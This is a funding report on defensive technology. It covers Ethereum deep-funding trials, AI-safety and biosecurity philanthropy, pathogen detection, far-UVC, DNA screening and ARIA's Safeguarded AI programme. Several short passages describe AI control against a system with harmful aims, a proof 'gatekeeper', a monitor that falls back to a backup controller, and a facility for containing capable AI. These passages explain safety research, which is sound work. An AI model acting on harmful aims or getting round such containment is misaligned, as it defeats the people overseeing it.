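At the time of the update, go-ethereum's actual share was 3.1 percent, which would leave this library $434. The organisers expected to pay about 100 main projects and some 2,900 dependencies. If every main project kept 80 percent, the dependencies would share $70,000, an average of about $24 each. A pool this size can't support the obscure libraries the method was meant to find, though the method might suit a much larger pool.

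### The trials of 2025 and 2026

Buterin started the experiment with a $200,000 prize pool, according to kronosapiens (2025). The organisers have since run several contests and markets that paid for quite different things.

| Trial | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model contest with a June 2025 deadline | $30,000 in prizes and $20,000 for better contest designs | Entrants published their methods |
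| Contest on 45 Ethereum code repositories, to September 2025 | $25,000 from the Ethereum Foundation | 30 entries; the winning model divided funds among the repositories |
| Trial prediction market, late 2025 | Over $10,000 staked by traders | Of ten subsidised traders, five made a profit and three a small loss |
| GG24 deep funding round, from late 2025 | $350,000 to distribute | About 500 judgements on 98 repositories and their dependencies; no final division published |
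| Write-ups of models for GG24, 2026 | $10,000 in prizes | Entrants published their methods |

The prize terms for the June contest come from *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, and the figure of $25,000 from the Ethereum Foundation comes from *Gitcoin OSS Domain*. Most of these sums are prizes for people who build models. Only the GG24 round had a substantial amount for the software itself. The 2025 trials also left the central idea largely untested, because they ranked projects by their importance to Ethereum as a whole, which Gasquez points out in *Deep Funding* did not yet require a graph.

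For GG24, the organisers replaced Buterin's mixture of models with a prediction market, whose prices determine how the funding is divided. Traders buy and sell tokens that represent each project's share, and they profit if their estimates are closer than the market's to the jurors' later judgements. If a project buys its own tokens until the market price puts its originality at 100 percent, and the jurors later settle on 80 percent, each token pays out 80 cents and anyone who paid more loses money.

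That loss deters cheating only if it exceeds the extra grant money. A project that raised its share of the pool from 1 to 2 percent would gain $3,500, but traders had made only $1,500 of trades in total by the time of the update. With so little trading, a project might lose less by distorting the price than it would gain in grant money.

The design depends on jurors being more reliable than they are. Kronosapiens analysed 611 comparisons by 51 jurors and found 89 percent agreement when the two projects were very different, but only 63 percent when they were similar, where chance would give 50 percent. Disagreement over the order of similar projects matters less, because they should receive similar amounts anyway, but the size of the differences jurors reported is more worrying. In *Lessons from Building Verdict* (2026), Allan Niemerg, one of the round's operators, reports that the typical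 juror rated one project five times as valuable as another, while the ratio that best reconciled all the answers was typically 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as the coding tool Remix. Once combined with the other answers, that comparison gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding.

Niemerg built a new app, Verdict, that shows jurors an AI-written summary of each project and suggests an answer. An AI agent also cut a list of 13,099 dependency links to 5,314 that seemed to matter, for about $10–15 in computing costs, and another AI process drafted the shares. Maintainers found that the drafts usually identified the most important dependencies, and they corrected perhaps four to seven entries each. But only about 20 people completed the whole process in three months, even after Buterin publicised the app. Niemerg concludes that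 the main obstacle is motivation and suggests that every project should have to supply a juror before it can receive money. This would bring in knowledgeable people with a stake in the result.

AI help creates a risk of circular reasoning. Buterin wanted AI to be the engine and people the steering wheel, but an AI model now suggests answers to the jurors, and AI-generated shares set the opening prices in the dependency market. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* found that the best strategy was to stay close to the published starting weights. If jurors also stay close to the numbers they start with, they may agree with a model only because both started from the same numbers.

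The design also still gives insiders a role. A committee of three decides which juror judgements count. One member is a round operator, and the other two come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose projects were in the earlier trial and carried over into the round. The organisers acknowledge that the committee has significant power and call it a stopgap.

### How much reached defensive technology

Most of this money paid for Ethereum's own software, and Optimism's rewards went to work that helped Optimism. GG24 had about $1.8 million across all its programmes, including $150,000 (8 percent) for privacy. That round accepted 93 projects and used a secret voting system that stops people from proving how they voted, which makes votes hard to buy. The privacy money and the 2026 security round together come to roughly $1.3–1.6 million for projects with a clear defensive purpose. The developer tools and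 deep funding rounds also paid for software whose failure could expose users to theft, but security was only one of many reasons to support it.

Protecting wallets from thieves counts as cyber defence in Buterin's scheme, but it mostly benefits cryptocurrency owners and does little for hospitals or water companies.

The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Ethereum's development, makes a wider range of grants. Its *Funded Projects* page lists 1,179 grants since 2024. The page gives each grant's field but not its amount, so outsiders can't calculate a total for security or privacy. Three of the 15 most recent entries are labelled "security", and two of those are for conferences. Another is a privacy grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights.

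The Ethereum Foundation (2026) also lists two second-quarter grants relevant to AI. Steward is a wallet whose AI assistant runs entirely on the owner's computer, so the owner doesn't have to send financial details to an AI company. Transaction Assertions lets users set conditions on what a payment may do before they sign it, which could limit the damage if a person or a program makes a mistake. The foundation is also looking for weaknesses across Ethereum, from wallets to the core network, through Trillion Dollar Security, a programme it began in 2025.

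One result of a security programme called ETH Rangers clearly helped people outside Ethereum. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) reports that a participant discovered how a hacking group was using lookalike letters to get past Zoom's check for suspicious names, and that Zoom then fixed the weakness. The programme also paid for training courses whose students later reported more than 110 software flaws. These results are better evidence of defensive value than the size of a matching pool, although the foundation does not estimate how many attacks they prevented.

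Gitcoin nearly became an explicit d/acc funder. Early in 2026 its chief of staff, Mathilda DV.eth (2026), proposed in *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* that it end its general rounds and spend the year on d/acc, with three to five themed campaigns and partners at least matching its money. One reader took the draft to mean about $150,000 in matching funds, compared with more than $1 million for Gitcoin's running costs that year. The first-quarter report in *Gitcoin DAO* (MathildaDV, 2026) still announced the programme.

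By July, Gitcoin (2026) had decided to build an app that directs people to local shops, events and volunteer work. It still had $10.2 million in its matching pool, but MathildaDV reported that future funding would shift from open-source software towards local jobs, mutual aid and physical space. Neither document mentions the d/acc campaigns, which suggests Gitcoin has dropped them.

### When the grant runs out

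Gitcoin and Optimism both changed direction within a few months of each other, and projects that relied on either had to look elsewhere. Raul Romanutti of the Ethereum Foundation describes how badly prepared many teams are for this in *This Is Fine (Until the Grant Runs Out)* (2026). The foundation found that its grantees usually have the technical skill they need but lack a clear, workable plan for lasting income and the business experience to carry one out. Many depend on one main funder and start looking for others only when the money is almost gone.

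Romanutti gives no figures for how common this is, and the foundation would benefit if its grantees needed it less. Still, the diagnosis fits how these funding rules have worked. Quadratic funding requires a new campaign for each round, and retroactive rewards are uncertain and may arrive in a token whose price has fallen, so neither is a good way to pay monthly salaries.

The foundation responded with Project Odin, which places an adviser with a team for a year to study its options, approach possible customers and funders, and prepare contracts. The first participant is the team behind Vyper, a programming language designed to make Ethereum programs easier to check. Programs written in Vyper hold more than $2.3 billion, and the team is developing AI-assisted formal verification. The team could sell support and training while grants continue to pay for research.

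Vyper is a favourable test case because its users have a lot of money at stake and know they depend on the language. Few companies would buy a support contract for a small library they don't know they are using. Such projects may still need grants, which Odin could help them find.

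## Foundation grants for AI safety, security and biological defence

Projects that no customer will pay for often apply to foundations, which now give much more than the crypto funds do. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year, about five times Balvi's total funding of $200 million. Most publicly traceable foundation money pays for policy work and research on AI models, with a much smaller share going to tools that protect people directly.

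### From a research agenda to a signed grant

Many foundation grants start with a request for proposals, a public notice of the work a funder wants to pay for. Grantmakers choose the subjects before publishing the request, and an idea outside those subjects has little chance, however good it is. At Coefficient Giving, choosing them usually involves a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for researchers who want to train with the funder's staff.

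The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies. Its *Request for Proposals* on security covers AI tools that find software flaws, systems with provable security (including formal verification), and computing that no single company controls. This focus is closer to d/acc than that of most foundation programmes. Foresight holds other security proposals to a "significantly higher bar" and rejects anything outside security.

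Applicants fill in a form with a budget and a plan. Foresight's staff check each proposal's fit and quality, send the strong ones to technical advisers, and may follow up with written questions or a short call. Foresight has four deadlines a year and aims to decide within eight weeks of each. Someone who applies on 1 July, just after a deadline, may wait until late November for an answer.

Foresight awards $4.5–5.5 million a year in total, typically in grants of $10,000 to a little over $300,000. It caps overheads at 10 percent of direct research costs and may pay larger grants in instalments that depend on progress. Grantees send brief reports on their spending and milestones. Foresight now says it is shifting the programme's focus, will fund only a few exceptional projects from the third-quarter round, and may take longer than usual to make decisions.

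Applicants to Coefficient Giving's 2026 biosecurity round first submitted an expression of interest of at most 500 words, according to *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*. This spared them from drafting a full budget for a project the funder didn't want. The round closed on 11 May, and Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* sets a target of replying to all applicants by the end of June. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, funds research on trustworthy AI. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers grants of two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to over $5 million, for projects of one to three years.

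Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants without any such call. Its staff look for promising people and ask them for plans, and lately they have done so quickly. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to the foundation's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to start an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. Through *Project Tailwind* (2026), the foundation is also looking for people to found new AI safety organisations.

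Fast approval partly answers the objection based on short timelines, but it also means fewer people can stop a bad grant. Potential applicants outside the grantmakers' network may never hear that money was available.

### Regrantors and recommenders

In regranting, a funder gives budgets to individuals outside the foundation, each of whom can award grants alone. On Manifund, the site where Buterin backed the mosquito drones, regrantors can approve a grant within days and every proposal is public. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders for people seeking money, counts 234 Manifund grants worth about $6 million in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000. Regranting suits small, early projects that would barely justify a foundation's paperwork, but regrantors will mostly fund people they already know.

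The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It combines the opinions of several recommenders without requiring them to agree. Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do for every applicant, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. Tallinn similarly estimates the value of letting each recommender direct more of his money. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the decision among the recommenders.

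Suppose a recommender has $200,000 to direct. She rates the first $100,000 for a sensor laboratory at ten points per dollar and anything beyond that at three. She rates a policy group at five points for every dollar. The laboratory gets the first $100,000 and the policy group gets the second. Another recommender could rate the laboratory at zero without cancelling her choice, because the fund adds the recommendations together.

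This lets an applicant succeed when a few recommenders strongly favour it, even if most do not. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The six recommenders on the main track accounted for $46,000 of that, and the three on the freedom track accounted for the rest. A majority vote might have given the institute very little. To offset the influence of a few enthusiasts, the fund adds a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's estimates. Tallinn can still adjust the final amounts.

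In the 2025 round, twelve recommenders endorsed $34.33 million in grants, but applicants had received only $6.15 million of it when the fund announced the total. That money came through speculation grants, which are quick early payments that also guarantee a place in the main round. Another $18.47 million was awaiting distribution. The remaining $9.71 million consisted of matching pledges, which Tallinn will pay only if other donors contribute. Matching pledges made up nearly $1.4 million of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.6 million.

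### Who gives, and how much

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | About $350 million expected |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million recommended | $20–40 million expected |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety | $10 million | About $20 million expected |
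| AI Safety Fund | Over $5 million to 11 grantees | No total announced |
| Foresight Institute, AI security call | $4.5–5.5 million a year | The same, before its change of focus |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Nothing | Over $130 million in preparation by June |

The figures for Schmidt Sciences and Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which describes many of its numbers as best guesses. The other figures come from the funders themselves, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 estimate. The rows overlap slightly because some funders give through one another.

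Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024, so its annual giving will have grown about sixfold if it reaches $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Many of these commitments are to named grantees, which this report calls awards, but some of the money will be paid years later. For example, a recent grant to Redwood Research covers two years, and one to the research group Epoch AI covers three.

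The total for Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety grants depends on what is counted. The *Bulletin* puts it at $400 million, based on the foundation's public grant database. Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million covers technical safety, security and efforts to bring people into the field, and may leave out some of its policy grants.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the much smaller AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. Together they put in over $10 million. In 2025 the fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, an association that the same four companies founded,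 took over. The companies' association now manages grants for testing their products, which is a reason to prefer an independent manager, though it doesn't make the research wrong.

### The OpenAI Foundation's promises and awards

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In late 2025 OpenAI promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", its term for protecting society against the risks of AI. The Associated Press (2025) reported that OpenAI had not said how quickly it would give the money away.

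Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience work, gave smaller numbers in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026. He wrote that the foundation expected to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the next year. It was "working to finalize" over $130 million in grants for AI resilience and would name the recipients soon. The resilience programme covers four subjects: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The last has little to do with defence against attacks, so the $130 million is not a total for defensive technology.

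| Amount | Status |
|---|---|
| $25 billion | Promised, without a timetable, for health and AI resilience together |
| Over $1 billion | Expected over about a year, for several programmes |
| Over $130 million | AI resilience grants in preparation in June 2026 |
| $17.2 million | Awarded to SecureBio for detecting pathogens |

On 1 October the June essay was still the latest news on AI resilience on the OpenAI Foundation's home page. The foundation's award to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, appears to be its only defensive grant whose recipient, amount and purpose are public. The award equals about 13 percent of the $130 million and less than a tenth of one percent of the $25 billion.

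The foundation has been more open about its other grants. In September 2026, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) described recipients of over $125 million for health data. On 1 October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) listed all 163 community nonprofits that would share $50 million. The foundation may need longer to settle resilience grants because details of security work can be sensitive. The $130 million remains a plan until it names the other recipients.

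The SecureBio grant also raises a conflict of interest, because another SecureBio team tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* says that the testing team has separate leadership and budgets, and that the grant can pay only for detection and doesn't limit what anyone at SecureBio may publish. These protections are sensible, but they can't remove the temptation to stay on good terms with a donor who might renew the grant. The best check is whether the testing team keeps publishing unwelcome results.

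### What the grants pay for

Sorting grants by what they should produce roughly shows how "AI safety funding" differs from "defensive technology funding", though people often use the terms interchangeably. "Research on AI models" here covers work that tests, explains or changes AI systems. "Protective tools" covers anything that would help people outside an AI company block, detect or survive an attack or outbreak, including the research needed to build it. "Policy and training" also includes advocacy, journalism, forecasting and recruiting researchers.

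| Sample | Research on AI models | Protective tools | Policy and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, all 11 projects of 2025 | 10 projects | 1 project | None |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 15 largest recommendations of 2025 | $2.1 million (12%) | $2.3 million (13%) | $12.5 million (74%) |
| Coefficient Giving, four AI grants it highlighted in 2026 | $240 million (78%) | None | $68 million (22%) |
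| Open Philanthropy, 24 biosecurity grants of about 2023–2025 | None | $14.1 million (44%) | $18.0 million (56%) |

Only one of the AI Safety Fund's eleven projects, at the California Institute of Technology, is a protective tool. It is meant to detect dangerous proteins that imitate harmless or familiar ones. Most of the other ten projects measure what AI models can do, for example whether they help people attack industrial control systems. A government or company can learn from such tests that it needs a defence, but the tests don't provide one.

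The 15 recommendations make up nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. Eleven went to organisations such as the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalists. The recommendations for protective tools went to SecureDNA, which checks orders for synthetic DNA, and SecureBio. SecureBio's grant was for general support, so some of it may have paid for testing AI models. Counting the whole grant as research would cut the share for protective tools from 13 to 9 percent.

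*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside analysis of all 89 organisations in the round, assigned 86 percent of the money to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity. It sorted organisations by subject rather than by what they produce, so a think tank that writes about AI law and a team that builds software against AI-assisted hackers would both count as AI.

Coefficient Giving's four grants are much larger than anything else in the table. The biggest, $160 million, is its largest ever for AI safety. It goes to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will study alignment. Redwood Research received over $70 million for work that includes AI control, which tries to keep an AI system from doing serious damage even if it has harmful aims. With Tsimerman's $10 million, these grants total at least $240 million for research on AI models. The other $68 million is for Epoch AI, which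 tracks AI progress and is counted here under policy and training because it mainly informs the public. The foundation picked these four grants to illustrate its growth, so they may not be typical. Its biosecurity programme is separate.

The word "defensive" fits that programme better, because half of the 24 grants on Open Philanthropy's list paid for sensors, drugs, air disinfection and similar work. Even there, policy and training received more money, largely because of three grants of over $4 million each to policy organisations.

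Some funders count alignment as defence, which would move most of the Resolution and Redwood money into the middle column. Under the narrower rule, very little of the AI money in these samples pays for anything a hospital or water company could install.

### Detecting an unknown pathogen

Most disease surveillance looks for familiar symptoms or tests for particular pathogens. *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, a call for proposals from the pandemic-defence nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity, points out that this leaves health authorities badly prepared for a new or engineered pathogen. A person could carry and spread one for weeks before anybody knew what to test for.

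SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, whose work continues as SecureBio Detection, tries to detect biological threats without a list of what to look for. Its staff and partners collect sewage and nasal swabs, and a laboratory reads fragments of all the genetic material in them, a technique called metagenomic sequencing. Software compares the fragments with known genomes and flags suspicious ones, such as a piece of a familiar virus joined to a sequence that doesn't belong there. An AI system helps analyse the flagged fragments.

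The method has to read many billions of fragments because a new virus would make up very little of what is in a sewer. SecureBio aims to average 80 billion read pairs a week, with each pair read from the two ends of one fragment. If one fragment in ten billion came from the virus, that would turn up about eight viral fragments a week. SecureBio's laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because the chemicals and disposable parts are expensive.

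Open Philanthropy paid for much of the early work. Its grants included $570,000 for a pathogen early-warning project and $3.43 million for the observatory. In November 2024 it added $4 million over three years for SecureBio as a whole, according to its grant page *SecureBio — General Support*. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million is more than twice the total of those three grants.

SecureBio will use the new money to cut the time between taking a sample and having a usable result from 14 days to three within a year. In the 11 days saved, the number of people infected would grow about 13-fold if it doubled every three days, and would roughly triple if it doubled every week. SecureBio will also use the grant to extend nasal sampling to three more cities.

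SecureBio says it has shown that detection works without a list of what to look for, but not that it works fast enough to protect people. It still has to check that the laboratory doesn't miss whole classes of virus, and it plans to hire outsiders to look for ways to evade the system. The observatory is a working pilot, and a network large enough to protect a country would cost much more. SecureBio hopes the pilot's results will show governments what a full system would cost and deliver. A full system would also depend on someone acting on its alarms.

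### Disinfecting air with far-ultraviolet light

Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so buildings normally use them where the light won't reach people. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength, usually about 222 nanometres. It inactivates germs but barely penetrates the outer layers of the skin and eye, so a lamp could disinfect the air in an occupied classroom. Like an air filter, it would also work against germs that nobody has identified.

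Grants for far-UVC are much smaller. Open Philanthropy's list includes $754,525 for a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria and general grants of $50,000 in 2023 and $900,000 in 2024 to Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on far-UVC among other things. It also includes $400,000 to Convergent Research, which Open Philanthropy describes as funding for far-UVC, disease surveillance and protective equipment. Even if all four grants had gone entirely to far-UVC, the total would be $2.1 million, about a twelfth of what SecureBio received from Open Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation.

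The most visible product is Blueprint's 266-page study of far-UVC. *Exploring Far-UVC* describes the study and Blueprint's plans to hire a director for a programme on airborne infection and someone to deal with government. A thorough study is useful because building managers and regulators need answers about the lamps' safety, and about the ozone they produce, before managers will buy them. But none of these four grants was specifically for fitting lamps in ordinary buildings and counting infections. Without evidence that the lamps reduce infections there, a school has little reason to choose far-UVC over better ventilation or the filters that Balvi also supports.

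Air disinfection may receive more money. Coefficient Giving included it in the biosecurity funding call that closed in May 2026. At the time, it expected to give over $100 million to biosecurity that year. Zaremba also lists indoor air cleaning among the technologies the OpenAI Foundation wants to strengthen.

### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA, and a supplier that checks the sequence first may catch someone trying to assemble a dangerous virus. SecureDNA provides software for these checks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA in 2025, the largest sum for any protective tool in the round. SecureDNA had received $80,000 of that by the time of the announcement, and the rest did not depend on matching donations.

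Screening works only if nearly all suppliers do it, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't. Wide adoption therefore matters more for screening than for air filters, which help the people in a room even if their neighbours have none. A foundation can fund free screening software, but it cannot force a company to turn customers away. Buterin's complaint about the Future of Life Institute also applies if funders treat screening as sufficient, but screening is a fair use of money as one defence among several.

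### The power of a few donors

Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 70 percent of the 2025 giving listed in the *Bulletin*, so its judgement strongly affects which ideas get funded. Early in 2026 it was reviewing applications for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning. On 25 February, less than three weeks after the call closed, it announced that it was winding down its whole forecasting fund. The *Request for Proposals* says it would still evaluate the applications but expected to fund fewer than it had originally announced. The foundation may have had good reasons, but researchers in a field with one main funder have no obvious alternative when that funder withdraws.

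Coefficient Giving has responded by bringing in more donors. It reports in its review of 2025 that it directed over $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, more than double the previous year's amount. This covers all its causes, including global health, and is about a fifth of its total giving. The new donors make its funding sources more diverse, but they do less for the variety of ideas because the same staff still advise on where the money should go.

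The Survival and Flourishing Fund goes further by giving separate groups of recommenders their own say over grants. In 2025 it expected the freedom track's three recommenders to direct $2–4 million, but they directed almost $14 million. The fund's matching pledges also give applicants a reason to find other supporters. A newer fund, Lightcone Commons, uses the same method and plans four rounds a year. Its initial money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, so although the way of choosing grants is more diverse, the donors are largely the same.

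Many of these fortunes also depend on AI. In September, the technology journalist Alina Maria Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety money depended on AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. The company has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they'll give away 80 percent of theirs, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. These gifts could greatly increase the number of donors, but they could also make more of the field's income depend on the same few share prices.

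In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI. One person he consulted passed on an estimate that such a crash had a 10 percent chance of happening, but would have guessed higher. Another replied that safety funding may matter less if AI has stalled. That seems right for some alignment research, but it is much less convincing for air disinfection and disease surveillance, which would be worth having even if AI made no further progress. Grantees in those fields would lose their funding too.

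Some donors also have a financial reason to avoid certain subjects. A charitable fund that consists of AI shares loses value, at least on paper, if governments slow the industry down. This interest clearly doesn't control everyone, since Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits and liability laws for AI, but it is a good reason to want some donors whose money comes from elsewhere. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, has given $3.4 million to study how well AI models' test scores predict what the models can do in a real biology laboratory (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*, 2026).

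### More papers than tools

The Hewlett grant is also for research, and critics complain that the field produces many more papers than working defences. The samples above mostly support that complaint. The Foresight Institute asks for usable security tools, but its examples of past grants include a threat analysis, a test of AI models' hacking skills, a training course and a database of incidents. The database and the course may well help defenders, but none of the four stops an attack by itself.

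The funders argue, in part, that the most important problems are in the AI models themselves. Coefficient Giving thinks AI could transform the world within the next few years. If that's right, and an AI system with harmful aims is the main danger, learning to build safe models could prevent more harm than any number of sensors. Zaremba adds that companies already spend heavily on the safety of their own models, so independent groups are needed to check their work. This is a serious defence of the research, but it depends on AI companies using the results, which a foundation can't make them do.

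Research has to come first, which justifies much of the early spending on papers, though less of it each year. SecureBio needed years of laboratory work before anyone could ask whether its alarm was fast enough, and few cities would install far-UVC lamps without safety studies. But the need for research doesn't explain why so few grants pay for installation, maintenance or trials in real buildings once a technology is ready for them.

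Money no longer seems to be the main obstacle at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. It says it is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It encourages grantees to spend more on salaries and computing power. A protective device usually needs engineers, manufacturers and someone to sell it, and few of the research groups that foundations know best employ such people.

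### Shares in place of grants

Entrepreneur First, an investor that backs individuals before they have a company, launched a programme called def/acc in 2024 for founders who want to build defensive technology. The name is a variation on Buterin's d/acc. Participants find a co-founder and choose a product, and Entrepreneur First invests in exchange for shares in the new company. The founders don't have to report on a research plan, but they need customers.

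Equity can also provide more money later if the product sells. Red Queen Bio, which works on defences against AI-assisted biological weapons, raised $15 million in November 2025 in a round led by OpenAI, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). That is close to the size of SecureBio's grant, but the investors may get their money back. Foundations have also begun to invest. Coefficient Giving holds stakes in AI and biosecurity companies and has promised future equity from them to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

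An investor will want the company to charge for its product, and often to keep part of it secret, which conflicts with d/acc's preference for open tools. Equity makes sense for a sensor that hospitals would buy, but almost no sense for public goods such as the file-unpacking library or a network that monitors a city's sewage.

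## ARIA and the Safeguarded AI programme in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research that may well fail but would matter a great deal if it succeeded, including public goods that offer investors no return. Parliament created the agency by statute, and the government department responsible for science sponsors it (ARIA, 2025). ARIA launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop mathematical guarantees for powerful AI systems. About a year and a half later, it shifted the programme's focus to protecting ordinary software from attackers who use AI.

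### One director decides

Each ARIA programme has a director, who publishes a thesis explaining the premise behind the programme and then chooses the projects. Experts inside and outside the agency review proposals and advise the director, who makes the choice and must justify it internally. The director can consider how the projects fit together, so a good proposal may lose to a weaker one that fills a gap in the programme.

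This is quick, but as with Balvi, one person's technical opinions can steer everything. ARIA is much more open than Balvi. It publishes its theses, calls for proposals and lists of projects, so outsiders can see what a director believed and when the director changed course. The UK AI Security Institute, another public body, makes separate grants.

### A guarantee for an electricity grid

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, thought that testing could never show an AI system to be safe. A tester can ask only so many questions, and a model that passes may still fail on one that nobody asked. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a guarantee that covers every plausible situation. If I is the set of plausible starting conditions and C is any one of them, the guarantee has this form:

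For every C in I: P(unsafe outcome, given C) ≤ p

One of Dalrymple's examples is balancing an electricity grid, which means matching supply to demand from moment to moment. Balancing cost the UK £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), so even a small improvement would save a lot of money.

Engineers would first build a world model, a mathematical description of the grid that includes power stations, cables, weather and demand. AI models would help to write it, and people would check every change. The engineers would then write a safety specification. In Dalrymple's example, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The specification makes this comparison because some blackouts will happen whatever the AI does.

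Next, the developers would train an AI controller to run the grid, and another AI system would look for a proof that the controller meets the specification. The result is a proof certificate, which is hard to find but easy to check. One kind of certificate gives every possible state of the grid a danger score. Suppose the score is never negative, starts below 1, and is at least 10,000 in any state where the grid has failed. Suppose also that, with the AI in control, the score never rises on average from one moment to the next. A standard theorem then says:

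P(the grid ever fails) ≤ starting score ÷ 10,000 < 1/10,000

If people come to harm only when the grid fails, the controller meets the specification. Finding a suitable score for a real grid might take an enormous search, but a small, well-understood program can check the score, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper" because the controller would go into service only if its proof passed.

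The weak point is the world model. If the engineers leave sabotage out of it, the proof does not cover sabotage. Human review reduces this risk, and so would a monitor that compares readings from the real grid with the model and switches to a simpler backup controller when they disagree. Neither can guarantee that the model is complete.

Dalrymple's largest hope was for a political outcome in which the leading AI developers would use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems. He argued that they might find this in their interest if such systems could be ready within 15 years and could deliver more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. The original programme was a safety technology in the three-way division that Sandberg uses, because it restrained the AI itself.

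### Where the £59 million went

ARIA divided the programme into tooling, machine learning and applications. The table shows the sums announced for each part, including the later cybersecurity work.

| Part of the programme | Announced funding | Teams or projects |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5 million | 22 |
| Proof infrastructure and human–AI interfaces | £14.2 million | 3–6 planned |
| Social, legal and political questions | No separate figure | 6 |
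| Machine learning, first phase | £1 million | Up to 5 |
| Machine learning, second phase | £18 million, later moved to tooling | 1 planned, then cancelled |
| Physical applications, first phase | No separate figure | 9 |
| Cybersecurity | £22 million | 8 |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the 22 theory projects, and ARIA also names the six teams working on social questions. The £14.2 million figure comes from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice to applicants, and the £1 million figure from ARIA's *Funding opportunities*. The nine application teams appear in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

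These figures add up to £58.7 million, and ARIA still gives the total as £59 million. That would leave £300,000 for the 15 teams with no separate figure, which is implausibly little, so ARIA has probably spent less than it announced on some parts or found extra money for others. Most of the figures in the table are therefore best read as commitments, not payments.

### Cancelling the largest award

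In autumn 2025 ARIA was close to choosing a non-profit to receive the £18 million. The winner would have developed the machine learning for Dalrymple's design, which ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025) describes as a secure facility for using the most capable AI while keeping it contained.

In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for, and he told two colleagues that he would probably choose no winner. One of them, the chief technology officer, asked why they didn't stop. The chief executive agreed to stop during a call shortly before applications were due to close.

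ARIA cancelled the programme's biggest award because it expected the result to be achieved without its funding. Few funders do this, and a public agency with more committees might have spent the money anyway. The decision was sound, but it was hard on the applicants, since up to five teams had received funding to spend three and a half months on full proposals.

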